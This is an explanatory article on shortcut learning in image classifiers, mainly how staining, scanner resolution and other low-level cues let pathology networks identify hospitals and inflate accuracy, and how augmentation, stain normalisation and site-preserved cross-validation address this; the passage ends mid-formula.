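# Shortcut learning from staining, resolution and other low-level image cues, and whether data augmentation prevents it

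## What is a low-level shortcut, and what do cropping, colour jitter and grayscale conversion do to an image?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that learns from labelled examples to sort pictures into categories. Developers judge it by how often it classifies new pictures correctly. This does not reveal which features it uses, and those can have little to do with what the picture shows. For example, if most of the tumour images in a collection come from a laboratory that uses a strong purple dye, the classifier can use purple to identify tumours, at least within that collection.

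A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not where people will use the model. Researchers call a model's reliance on such cues shortcut learning. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) also lists the names spurious correlations, confounders and Clever Hans behaviour. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do sums but was responding to its questioner's body language.

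Low-level shortcuts are properties of the pixels, such as colour, sharpness or compression traces, that a network can detect without recognising anything in the picture. Other shortcuts are objects in the scene, such as the grass that usually surrounds a cow. Low-level shortcuts cause particular trouble in medical imaging because both the pixel properties and the share of patients who are ill vary between hospitals.

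### Shortcuts and overfitting

The standard account, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), defines shortcuts as decision rules that score well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real use. The paper demonstrates this with a small network trained on drawings of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does well on new drawings with the same layout, but drops to random guessing when the researchers move the shapes elsewhere, because it learned location instead of shape. Shape seems the obvious rule to people, but at least two other rules fit the training drawings equally well, location and the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller).

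Shortcut learning is easily confused with overfitting, but the remedies differ. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (Lin, Weng and colleagues, 2024) describes overfitting as an excessively complex model capturing random noise in its training data along with the meaningful patterns. The noise does not repeat in new images, so an overfitted model does badly on them even when they come from the same source. Developers routinely detect overfitting by setting aside a random part of the data and testing the model on it.

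A model that relies on a shortcut passes this check, because the images set aside contain the same cue. The test is in-distribution, meaning it uses images from the same sources as the training data. Exposing a shortcut generally requires an out-of-distribution test, which uses images from new sources. Adding more data from the old sources helps reduce overfitting but doesn't remove the shortcut, because the new images contain the same correlation. Geirhos and colleagues add that even very large datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

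Their medical example is a network that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays. It did well on scans from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and predicted pneumonia based on each hospital's rate of the disease.

### How a hospital leaves its mark on a slide

Images of stained tissue can contain shortcuts even without an added object such as a metal token. Each image is the product of a long manual process, which *Decoding (digital) histopathology* (Dammak, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes for computer scientists.

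Technicians first fix the tissue, usually in a formaldehyde solution that links its proteins together and stops decay. They freeze some samples instead, and Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) note in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* that each method produces its own artefacts. Technicians then embed the fixed tissue in paraffin wax and cut it into slices 2 to 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) thick. *Impact of Tissue Thickness on Computational Quantification of Features* reports that the thickness varies with the laboratory's choice, the technician's skill and the wear on the blade. In a thick slice, the nuclei overlap and fine detail disappears.

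The tissue slices are almost transparent, so they need dye, usually haematoxylin and eosin (H and E). Haematoxylin colours mainly the nuclei blue-purple, and eosin colours most of the rest pink. *StainCUT* points out that the result depends on the dye's concentration and manufacturer, the temperature, and how long the tissue spends in the dye. Automated staining machines reduce this variation but don't eliminate it.

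A scanner then turns the glass slide into a digital image. How much tissue each pixel covers matters to a network, and this can vary between scanners with the same magnification. Dammak and colleagues give the example of two scanners that both work at 40×, one at 0.5 micrometres per pixel and the other at 0.25. *SurGen*, a public collection of bowel cancer slides, has 40× scans at 0.1112 micrometres per pixel. A nucleus 10 micrometres across would therefore span 20, 40 or about 90 pixels. Two scanners with identical pixel sizes can also differ in sharpness, because the lens limits how much detail is captured and resampling can't recover the rest. Scanners that photograph a slide in tiles may leave seams where the tiles meet, and scanners that work line by line may leave bands.

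The last step is storage. A slide scanned at 40× can exceed 100,000 pixels on each side and 10 gigabytes, so laboratories compress it, often as JPEG. JPEG discards fine detail and processes the image in small square blocks, whose edges can remain faintly detectable. The slide is also too large for most networks, so software cuts it into small squares called patches, which the network receives one at a time. The stain, blur and compression are present in every patch, including any that contain no tumour.

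A hospital's site signature is the combined traces that preparation, staining and scanning leave on its slides. Howard and colleagues measured how well a network can identify the hospital from its slides, and they also include real differences between the hospitals' patients in the signature.

### Two hospitals and one stain

A classifier can score well by using a site signature, such as stain colour, instead of detecting tumours. In a simple example, hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 images. Tumours appear in 80% of A's images and 20% of B's, and A's slides are more purple while B's are more pink. A classifier that ignores the tissue and labels purple slides "tumour" and pink slides "healthy" is right about A's 800 tumours and B's 800 healthy samples, or 80% of the 2,000 images.

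Medical papers more often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose the classifier scores purple slides 1 and pink slides 0. A random tumour image comes from A with probability 0.8, and a random healthy image comes from B with probability 0.8, so the tumour image scores higher in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs. In another 32%, both images come from the same hospital and tie. Counting those ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8.

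At a third hospital with one uniform stain, the classifier gives every image the same score, so every pair ties and the AUROC is 0.5. Accuracy is a worse guide there because it depends on the stain's colour. If one image in ten shows a tumour, the classifier is 90% accurate when the stain is pink, because it labels every image healthy, and 10% accurate when the stain is purple, because it labels every image as tumour.

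Within the original collection, stain colour helps predict whether an image contains a tumour. The odds are 4 to 1 for an image from A, and a network that has also learned something about tumours will score higher by using both. But if that network is used at a hospital with A's shade of purple and a tumour in only one image out of ten, the true starting odds are 1 to 9, so the network starts from odds 36 times too high. *Artificial intelligence-based epigenomic, transcriptomic and histologic signatures of tobacco use* reports standardising its slides' colours before training because stain can act as a stand-in for the disease rate at the hospital of origin.

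### Three augmentations

Another response is augmentation, which randomly changes the training images so that the model sees more variation. The label stays the same, and software draws new random values each time an image is used in training.

*Random cropping* trains the network on a randomly chosen part of each image. *RandomResizedCrop*, the version in the widely used programming library PyTorch, by default selects between 8% and 100% of the original area, with an aspect ratio between 3:4 and 4:3, and resizes the crop to a fixed size. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), which introduced the SimCLR training method, uses the same ranges and an output of 224 by 224 pixels. If the original patch is also 224 pixels wide, the smallest square crop is about 63 pixels across, and resizing makes its contents 3.5 times larger. Most crops are enlarged less,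 but about one in five is enlarged at least twofold.

*Colour jitter* makes random changes to four properties:

- Brightness: multiply every pixel value by the same factor.
- Contrast: push pixel values away from the image's average gray, or pull them towards it.
- Saturation: do the same relative to a gray copy of the image, so that a factor of 0 leaves no colour.
- Hue: turn every colour by the same angle around the colour wheel, which moves purple towards blue or red.

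In PyTorch's *ColorJitter*, the user sets separate strengths for brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. With a contrast strength of 0.4, *ColorJitter* draws a factor uniformly between 0.6 and 1.4. Hue can shift by at most half a turn of the colour wheel. SimCLR uses strong settings, with contrast and saturation factors from 0.2 to 1.8 and hue shifts of up to a fifth of a turn in either direction. Stain jitter, a related method for tissue images, varies the estimated amounts of haematoxylin and eosin separately.

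*Grayscale conversion* replaces the red, green and blue values of each pixel with one weighted sum, which *transform_rgb_to_grayscale* gives as

L = 0.2989 R + 0.5870 G + 0.1140 B.

The program usually copies the gray value L into all three channels so that the input keeps the shape the network expects. Green makes up more than half of L because human eyes are most sensitive to it. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a purple nucleus with values (100, 60, 140) becomes a gray of 81, and pink surroundings with values (230, 150, 190) become a gray of 178. The conversion removes hue but keeps differences in brightness, so a heavily stained slide is still dark.

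Developers can convert every image to grayscale, both in training and in use, or convert only a random share of the training images. SimCLR converts one in five training images to grayscale and applies colour jitter to four in five. If the two are applied independently, 16% of the training images keep their original colours.

These recipes grew up around everyday photographs. *Data Efficient Contrastive Learning in Histopathology using Active Sampling* (2023) is one of the papers that carry all three over to tissue. Their likely effect on each low-level cue follows from the definitions:

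| Low-level cue | Random cropping | Colour jitter | Grayscale conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shade of the stain | no effect | shifts it at random | removes the hue |
| Darkness of the stain | no effect | shifts it at random | leaves most of it |
| Micrometres per pixel | varies the apparent value | no effect | no effect |
| Sharpness | softens enlarged crops | alters edge contrast, not blur | little effect |
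| Compression blocks | stretches and shifts the grid | leaves the grid | leaves the grid |
| Position in the frame | varies it | no effect | no effect |

Cropping only partly hides the micrometres per pixel, because with these settings it can enlarge a patch but hardly ever shrink it. Patches scanned at 0.5 micrometres per pixel will look like anything from 0.14 to 0.5, and patches scanned at 0.25 like anything from 0.07 to 0.25. These ranges overlap only partly, so a patch that looks like 0.4 can still be traced to the coarser scanner. Enlargement also adds no detail, so a patch scanned at 0.25 stays sharper than one scanned at 0.5 and enlarged to match. Cropping works better against position cues. Lin and colleagues trained a network to outline skin lesions on photographs that nearly always had the lesion in the middle, and it missed lesions near the edge. Training on off-centre crops fixed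 this.

### Stain normalisation is a different operation

Augmentation spreads the colours out. Stain normalisation maps every image towards one reference colouring, and developers must apply it in use as well as in training. A classic method, named after Reinhard, works in a colour space with one channel for lightness and two for colour. *A Hybrid Swin Transformer and Texture Feature Framework for Histopathological Classification* writes it, for each channel C, as

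C_norm = (C − μ_source) / (σ_source + ε) × σ_target + μ_target,

where μ is the channel's mean, σ its standard deviation, and ε a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a channel has mean 30 and standard deviation 10, and the reference has 20 and 8, a pixel at 40 moves to 28.

Matching averages patch by patch reduces colour differences that come from the tissue as well as those that come from the laboratory. A patch crowded with tumour nuclei is naturally more purple than a patch of connective tissue, for example, and the method makes the two more alike. Jitter has a milder version of the same drawback, since it trains the network to discount colour differences that may be informative.

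Specialists disagree about how far to trust normalisation. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology diagnosis and analysis*, call standardising colour and style indispensable for a homogeneous dataset. Dammak and colleagues tell developers not to rely on normalisation alone, and to train and validate on slides from many centres. Their advice looks safer. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* warns that normalisation can fail when a new hospital's slides look very unlike the reference, and that normalisation and stain augmentation both address only colour. Differences in slide thickness, scanner blur and compression blocks therefore remain after normalisation.

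## Why do networks learn colour and coarse brightness before the structure that matters?

A network that can recognise tumours may still rely on the colour of the dye, because training favours whichever useful feature is easiest to learn. This tendency, called simplicity bias, can make the network rely less on the tissue's structure than on colour, even when structure predicts the label better.

### How an easy feature crowds out a harder one

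Training starts from random weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The standard method, gradient descent, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, which for one image is −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The image's influence on the next step is proportional to 1 − p. With two categories, p starts at about 0.5 for every image. Once p reaches 0.99, the image has about a fiftieth of its initial influence.

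Networks learn the easiest feature first because different images adjust its weight in the same direction. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) prove this for a small network and artificial data in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. Each example contains two numbers, either of which is enough to determine its label. The first is +1 for one category and −1 for the other, while the second is 0 for one category and either +1 or −1 for the other. Every example pushes the weight on the first number in the same direction, whereas the pushes on the second number largely cancel out. The trained network therefore relies almost entirely on the first. Stain shade resembles the first number, since more purple always indicates "tumour" in a collection like that of hospitals A and B. Tissue structure is more like the second, because a nucleus can lie anywhere in the patch and no single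 dark pixel indicates a tumour.

Once the network has learned the easy feature, it classifies most images correctly. Those images then have less influence on training, so training does little to teach the network anything else. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this gradient starvation. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves, for a very wide network and two features, that making one feature stronger can reduce the trained network's response to the other. In its demonstration with points on a plane, a slight shift of the points lets the network separate the two categories by horizontal position alone, and the network then ignores vertical position. Longer training and several standard remedies for overfitting do not change this.

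The effect is weaker when the shortcut is often wrong. Stain colour predicts the correct label for 1,600 of the 2,000 images from hospitals A and B. A network that has learned only stain colour gives the correct label a probability of p = 0.8 on those images and p = 0.2 on the other 400. The average influence is then 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, compared with 0.5 at the start, and half of it comes from the 400 images where stain colour predicts the wrong label. If stain colour were right for 99% of the images, the average would be about 0.02.

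### Averages usually come first

In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They trained an identical network on artificial images that reproduced only each category's average and its covariances (how pairs of pixel values vary together). Tested on real photographs, the two networks were equally accurate for about the first 50 training steps. Networks trained on more realistic artificial images matched the original for 1,000 to 2,000 steps. Networks therefore seem to use averages and simple correlations first, and finer statistics later. A change of stain shifts the average of every pixel, so a network should learn to use it early.

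Coarse features don't always come first. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) made artificial images from waves of different fineness. In each dataset, one category used only one band of wave frequencies, and the networks learned that category first, even when the band was the finest of the four. *Err on the Side of Texture* (Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel, 2024) found that fine texture is also a strong cue in everyday photographs. How clearly a feature separates the categories matters more than how coarse it is. *Position* (2026) raises the possibility that part of the bias lies in the data. Networks may favour patterns that occur unusually often, and nature or the way people collect data may make coarse patterns common.

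The order in which a network learns features also depends on the training method. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses spectral gradient descent, a simplified relative of the newer training method Muon. In a simple linear network, ordinary gradient descent learns the strongest components first, while spectral gradient descent learns all components at the same speed. This removes that form of simplicity bias but may not remove shortcuts, because earlier work cited in the paper suggests that faster learning can increase reliance on spurious features.

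### Predictive cues and available cues

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. Availability covers whatever makes a network use a feature more than its predictivity justifies.

To vary the two separately, they generated data from a core feature z_c and a shortcut feature z_s. Each input x consists of 100 numbers:

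x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c,

where the w's are random directions and the α's set how strongly each feature appears. Changing an α adds no information about the label, so an ideal classifier would ignore it. Hermann and colleagues measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than the ideal classifier did. When both features were right 90% of the time, networks preferred the stronger one. With enough amplification, they preferred a shortcut that was right less often than the core feature. Linear networks showed little of this bias. One hidden layer with a nonlinear response was enough to produce it, and adding layers increased it.

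In their theory, a wide network with one hidden layer and a common type of nonlinearity is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger α × μ, where α is the feature's amplification and μ grows with its predictivity. A feature that predicts the label correctly 90% of the time has μ ≈ 1.28, and one that does so 85% of the time has μ ≈ 1.04. The network therefore becomes more sensitive to the weaker predictor once that feature's amplification exceeds about 1.24 times that of the stronger one. The proof relies on several approximations, so this threshold shouldn't be applied directly to a large image network.

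A feature's availability depends partly on how much of the image it covers. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square, using the colour of each shape as a feature, and ResNet-18 favoured the larger shape's colour even when it was less predictive. In photographs of birds on land or water, networks also recognised birds on misleading backgrounds better after the researchers made the background smaller or removed its colour. Stain covers an entire patch, whereas a nucleus 10 micrometres across, scanned at 0.5 micrometres per pixel, fills about 0.6% of a patch 224 pixels wide.

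Availability and predictivity are harder to separate outside such experiments. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rises as its correlation with the true label increases. A wider gap between two hospitals' tumour rates could therefore make their stains both more predictive and easier to learn.

### When the easy feature is the worse one

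Simplicity bias can reduce accuracy even on new data from the same source. Shah and colleagues gave networks one easy feature that was right 95% of the time and several harder ones that were always right. The networks used only the easy feature and scored about 95% on new examples. Both one-layer and two-layer networks scored 98% or more on the training examples, so they had apparently memorised many of the cases where the easy feature was wrong instead of learning the harder features. Networks trained without the easy feature learned the harder ones and scored 100%.

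In another experiment, Shah and colleagues joined handwritten digits to photographs, pairing every 0 with a car and every 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks classified the pairs perfectly, and replacing the photographs at random had essentially no effect on their output. Yet one of the four designs reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits this task and finds that the top-ranked components inside trained networks respond to the photographs. A network may therefore learn something about the harder feature without using it in its predictions.

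More training data can change which feature wins. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe the choice as a cost in bits:

cost = L + N × D,

where L is the length of the rule's description, N the number of training examples, and D the extra bits per example that the rule's poor predictions require. Suppose a colour rule has L = 100 and D = 0.30, and a shape rule has L = 10,000 and D = 0.05. Colour is cheaper up to 39,600 examples, and shape is cheaper beyond that.

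Marty and colleagues tested the idea on coloured handwritten digits. As they added data, networks switched from using colour to using shape, close to the predicted point. In a second set-up, each data source added its own watermarks, which were hard to learn but more predictive than shape. The networks used shape at first and switched to the watermarks when they had enough data. Across all the variations, predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

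This qualifies the rule that more data from the same sources doesn't prevent shortcut learning. More slides from hospitals A and B could help a network shift from using stain to using tissue structure, if structure is the better predictor. But the best predictor for those two hospitals combines the tissue with each hospital's tumour rate. A very large collection could therefore also teach the network subtler parts of the site signature.

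### Low-frequency shortcuts in tissue and other textures

In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (June 2026), Şirin, Hou and colleagues looked for the same problem in real images. They focused on tasks where the categories differ more in fine patterns spread across the image, as in tissue or fabric, than in the outline of one object.

Their tool is the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. In a colour channel of N by N pixels, the strength of each pattern is

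F(u,v) = c(u) c(v) Σ x(i,j) cos[π(2i+1)u/2N] cos[π(2j+1)v/2N],

where x(i,j) is the pixel in row i and column j, the sum runs over all pixels, and the c's are scaling constants. Larger u and v mean finer waves. When both are 0, both cosines equal 1, so F(0,0) is simply the channel's average times a constant. F(1,0) and F(0,1) capture gradual shading from top to bottom and from left to right. The transform loses nothing, and its inverse rebuilds the image.

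Şirin and colleagues group all patterns with the same u + v into one component. The first component is the average, and the second consists of the two shading patterns. They set chosen components to zero in every colour channel of both the training and test images, then trained a new network on the rebuilt training images. Removing the first 17 components deletes only 153 of the 50,176 values in a channel of 224 by 224 pixels, but it removes all the broadest variation.

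They also trained networks on unaltered images and removed one component at a time from the test images, treating the drop in accuracy as that component's contribution. In the texture tasks, most of the accuracy came from the lowest few components. This measurement alone could mislead, because a network may fail on altered images just because they look unfamiliar. Retraining on altered images is a fairer test. With ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, it gave these results on images from the same sources:

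| Images | Number | Categories | Accuracy after removing low frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal tissue (SPIDER) | 77,000 | 14 | up from 84% to 88% |
| Ground surfaces (GTOS) | 30,000 | 40 | up from 69% to 77% |
| Fabrics (TextileNet) | 350,000 | 27 | up |
| Real and AI-generated pictures (TinyGenImages) | 35,000 | 2 | up |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 60,000 | 10 | up by 0.6 points |
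| Galaxies (Galaxy MNIST) | 10,000 | 4 | down by about 1 point |
| Satellite views (EuroSAT) | 27,000 | 10 | down by about 1 point |

The largest gain was 10%. Şirin and colleagues say a network has a low-frequency shortcut when it depends mainly on the lowest frequencies and becomes more accurate on familiar images after retraining without them. This definition is broader than the usual one, which excludes rules that already lower accuracy on familiar data.

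Most of the improvement comes from removing the first component alone. For ground surfaces, removing it raised ResNet-50's average accuracy across six training settings from 69.0% to 76.0%, and removing more components raised it to 76.8% at best. For colorectal tissue, the average for ViT-Small, a vision transformer, rose from 78.5% to 82.1%, and to 82.7% at best. The first component is one number per colour channel, so removing it means subtracting the patch's average colour. Reinhard's stain normalisation starts with a similar subtraction, though in a different colour space.

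Şirin and colleagues use simplicity bias and gradient starvation to explain the gain from subtracting the average. That fits the evidence, but the subtraction also centres each image's values around zero, which may itself make training easier. The study doesn't examine data augmentation, so it doesn't show whether colour jitter would give the same gain.

### Corrupted images, resolution and colour

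The gains of up to 40% come from images with artificial fog. Fog mainly changes the low frequencies, and it lowered the accuracy of networks trained on unaltered texture images by as much as 70%, so it is unsurprising that a network trained without those frequencies was more accurate on foggy images. On blurred images, removing low frequencies from training sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, because the retrained networks depended more on the fine detail that blur destroys. A pathology network trained this way might therefore tolerate stain changes better but differences in scanner sharpness worse.

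Şirin and colleagues also used photographs with real changes of background. Networks trained on four kinds of background improved by up to 8% when tested on a fifth. But for tissue, they tested only artificial corruptions. Their results do not show that the low-frequency cue in the colorectal images came from particular hospitals, or that removing it helps at a new hospital.

Lower resolution made the shortcut stronger. As the images shrank from 224 to 112 and then 56 pixels across, the first component's contribution to accuracy rose from 24% to 33% and then 35% for colorectal tissue, and from 28% to 41% and then 47% for ground surfaces. Shrinking an image discards its finest waves, so the average and broad shading make up more of what is left.

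The shortcut involved brightness as well as colour. Şirin and colleagues split the images into one brightness channel and two colour channels. Removing low frequencies from only the brightness channel, or only the colour channels, gave lower accuracy than removing them from all three. Converting images to grayscale alone would therefore probably leave part of the shortcut in place.

### Does a different or larger network avoid it?

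The researchers tried four networks with between 2.5 and 25.6 million weights on images of tissue, fabrics and ground surfaces. Removing low frequencies raised accuracy in 10 of the 12 combinations of network and image type. The exceptions were two vision transformers trained on fabrics, where the people modelling the clothes and the photographic backgrounds added strong low-frequency cues. The benefit sometimes depended on how much they removed. With one setting of ViT-Small on ground surfaces, accuracy fell from 60% to 54% when they removed the first component and rose above 60% only after they had removed seven.

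Şirin and colleagues also tested foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many images, by feeding their outputs into a small classifier. When the researchers removed low frequencies from images of ground surfaces, DINOv2's accuracy rose by up to 1.5% on familiar images and 4% on corrupted ones. The accuracy of the much larger DINOv3 stayed level at first, while that of CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and text, dropped sharply. The researchers point out that CLIP, unlike DINOv2 and DINOv3, was trained without complex augmentation. The models also differ in size and training data, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of augmentation.

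Two pathology models differed in the same way on colorectal tissue. Hibou-L stayed near 90% after the first few components were removed, but CONCH fell sharply from 82%. ResNet-50, with less than a tenth as many weights as either, reached 88% without the low frequencies. Large-scale pretraining can therefore reduce the dependence, but not reliably. The sharp drops may partly reflect unfamiliar input, since the researchers kept the pretrained networks fixed and retrained only the final classifier.

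### Could removing low frequencies discard diagnostic information?

Subtracting a patch's average colour could remove useful information, as stain normalisation can, because average colour depends partly on the tissue. In the grayscale example, the purple nuclei have a green value of 60 and the pink surroundings have a value of 150. If nuclei fill half a patch, its average green value is 105. If they fill a tenth, the average is 141. Subtracting the average removes this direct sign of how crowded the nuclei are.

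A network can still estimate the density of nuclei after the subtraction, because nuclei and surroundings have values of −45 and +45 in the crowded patch, and −81 and +9 in the sparse one. If another laboratory's stain lowers every green value by 20, the subtraction cancels the change exactly, but it does not cancel differences in contrast, which stains also produce.

The higher accuracy on colorectal tissue suggests that the benefit outweighed any loss across those 14 categories together. Accuracy dropped slightly for galaxies and satellite views, which shows that low frequencies can carry useful information in other kinds of images. Even on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell sharply once the researchers removed more than six components.

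Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, describe a similar trade-off for regularisation, which penalises large weights during training. They show that when a shortcut is correlated with genuine causes, some penalties shrink the weights of both. If a shortcut and a genuine cause match perfectly, one common penalty may keep the shortcut and drop the cause. Subtracting a patch's average colour likewise removes differences in average colour whether or not they are shortcuts. Overall accuracy can also rise while accuracy on a rare tissue type falls, so a developer would need to check each tissue type separately, on slides from hospitals that supplied no training images.

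## How far can staining differences inflate results on tissue slides?

A network can score much lower when tested on slides from hospitals that supplied no training images. Howard and colleagues measured this drop using slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of more than 20,000 digital slides from 24 tumour types, with clinical and genetic records. Researchers have used TCGA to train networks that predict mutations, gene activity and survival from H and E slides, and in several studies they tested the networks only on other TCGA slides.

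The study covers more than 3,000 patients with six cancers: breast, colorectal, kidney, head and neck, and two types of lung cancer. Stain can act as a shortcut only if what the network has to predict varies between hospitals, as it usually does in TCGA. Among the breast cancer patients, age, ancestry, hormone receptor status, mutations in the gene TP53 and three-year survival without progression varied significantly between hospitals. Tumour stage varied between hospitals in all six cancers.

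### Networks name the hospital almost perfectly

Howard and colleagues trained Xception, a standard image network, to identify the hospital that had submitted each slide. A pathologist first outlined the tumour so that the network couldn't use pen marks or other debris outside it. Software then cut the outlined area into patches 302 micrometres wide, all at the same number of micrometres per pixel. The researchers scored the network by one-versus-rest AUROC, which counts one hospital's slides as positive and all the others as negative. The average over hospitals ranged from 0.964 in squamous lung cancer to 0.998 in kidney cancer.

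Recorded differences between the patients explain little of this. A network given only clinical variables averaged 0.623 at predicting the hospital, ranging from 0.511 for squamous lung cancer to 0.781 for colorectal cancer. For squamous lung cancer, the clinical variables were therefore almost useless for identifying the hospital, even though the images were nearly enough to identify it. According to *Open-source framework for detecting bias and overfitting for large pathology images* (2025), the squamous lung slides all came from the same type of scanner, though at two magnifications, so a difference between scanner models can't explain that result.

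Schmitt, Maron and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Variables in Deep Learning Digital Pathology*, controlled for the scanner by using 231 melanoma slides from four German institutes, all digitised with the same type of scanner and the same software. Their network identified each slide's institute with a balanced accuracy of 97.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. They conclude that the differences it detected most likely come from how each institute cuts, fixes, stains and mounts its tissue.

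Stain normalisation does little to stop models from identifying the hospital a slide came from. Howard and colleagues repeated their test after several kinds of normalisation, and the average AUROC stayed above 0.85 in every cancer. In each cancer, the largest fall came from one of two grayscale conversions. *Deep feature batch correction using ComBat for machine learning applications* reports AUROCs above 0.95 for colon and stomach slides, and little change after Macenko normalisation, which estimates a slide's two dye colours and maps them to a reference. *Do Tissue Source Sites leave identifiable Signatures in Whole Slide Images* likewise found no significant reduction from normalisation.

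### Networks pick up the hospital without training for it

A network can encode which hospital a slide came from without being trained to identify hospitals. *Biased data, biased AI* (Dehkharghanian, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues, 2023) compared two networks of identical design on 8,579 TCGA slides from 141 institutions. DenseNet121 was trained only on everyday photographs, while KimiaNet was also trained to distinguish 30 cancer types on TCGA slides. The researchers left both networks unchanged and trained a small classifier to identify the institution from their outputs.

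For slides from the 24 institutions that each supplied more than 1% of the total, the classifier identified the right institution 70% of the time with DenseNet's outputs and 86% with KimiaNet's. KimiaNet's outputs gave better results within every cancer type, so their advantage isn't only because hospitals specialise in different cancers. Indivumed's slides were easy to recognise even with DenseNet's outputs, probably because they have a strong purple tint whatever the organ.

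Dehkharghanian and colleagues conclude that KimiaNet used hospital traces to classify cancers. Those traces would have helped, since 57 of the 141 institutions supplied only one cancer type, and recognising one of those institutions identifies the diagnosis. But the experiment shows only that KimiaNet's outputs contain the traces. Training on tissue could have made the network more responsive to fine detail in general, including detail that happens to differ between hospitals.

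The traces did distort one practical use, image search, in which a pathologist submits a slide and gets back the most similar ones. Of 40 prostate cancer slides, 10 came from the University of Pittsburgh. The researchers searched with each of those 10 and kept the five closest matches. Of the 50 results, 43 were from Pittsburgh, compared with around 10 expected by chance. *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (2024) found that much newer pathology foundation models also retain the site signature.

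### Colour statistics and texture statistics

Howard and colleagues described each slide with two groups of numbers to find out why so much variation remains after normalisation. First-order statistics, such as the mean, standard deviation and skewness of the red, green and blue values, do not depend on where the pixels are. A change of dye affects them directly.

Second-order statistics describe which gray levels lie next to each other. They start from a table P, in which P(i,j) is the share of neighbouring pixel pairs with gray levels i and j. Contrast, for example, is

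contrast = Σ P(i,j) (i − j)².

Suppose half the pixels in an image have gray level 100 and half have 200. If they form a checkerboard, each pixel differs from its horizontal neighbour by 100, and the contrast is 10,000. If the dark pixels are all on the left and the light ones on the right, hardly any neighbours differ, and the contrast is close to 0. The two images have the same mean, standard deviation and other first-order statistics. Another second-order statistic, the angular second moment, is the sum of the squares of P(i,j). It equals 1 for a uniform image and is lower for a varied one.

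The researchers then compared how much each statistic varied between hospitals with how much it varied within each hospital. Across 888 breast cancer slides from 14 hospitals, normalisation reduced the differences in some colour statistics, but every texture statistic still separated the hospitals better than any colour statistic. In most of the cancers, the angular second moment separated them best, regardless of normalisation.

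This fits how normalisation works. Adding a constant to every pixel leaves each difference i − j unchanged, and rescaling the values changes the contrast but not which pixels are neighbours. Howard and colleagues don't recommend normalising texture too, because it is closely tied to tumour biology. They computed these statistics at 5 micrometres per pixel, where a nucleus is only about two pixels across. At that scale, some of the texture differences between hospitals may be differences in the tumours.

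### A planted stain

Howard and colleagues also built an artificial site signature so that they could vary stain and biology separately. They used breast cancer slides from the University of Pittsburgh alone to keep real differences in preparation small. The network had to pick out 23 target slides from 69.

The researchers varied the share of targets whose tumours lacked oestrogen receptors from 0 to 100%. The other 46 tumours all had the receptors, a biological difference that networks detect well. The researchers also added a stain artefact, which increased hue, saturation and brightness by up to 5%, to between 0 and 100% of the targets and to none of the rest.

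Without the artefact, the network performed better when more of the targets lacked receptors. This relationship broke down as the artefact spread to more targets, much as gradient starvation would predict. With the artefact on every target, the AUROC was 1.00 whatever the tumours were like. Normalisation didn't solve the problem. Even grayscale conversion, which worked best, lowered the AUROC only to 0.934. Grayscale conversion keeps brightness, which the artefact had changed along with colour.

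A stain shift of 5% or less can therefore be enough for near-perfect recognition. Real hospitals gave similar figures, both before normalisation and in grayscale. Howard and colleagues take this as a sign that networks recognise hospitals more through technical traces than through differences between patients. The similarity alone is weak evidence, since any sufficiently consistent cue would bring the AUROC close to 1. The poor performance of the clinical variables and the melanoma slides from a single type of scanner support their conclusion better.

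### Keeping each hospital on one side of the test

Cross-validation is the usual way to test a network on a limited collection. Developers divide the patients into, say, three groups called folds, train on two, test on the third, and repeat until each fold has been the test set. Standard cross-validation assigns patients to folds regardless of hospital, so slides from the same hospital end up in both training and test sets. Preserved-site cross-validation puts all of a hospital's patients into one fold.

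Assigning hospitals to folds at random creates a new problem, because one fold may receive most of the patients with the mutation or outcome of interest. Howard and colleagues therefore search for the assignment that minimises

error = Σ_c Σ_f (Σ_s m(s,c) n(s,f) − N(f)/k)².

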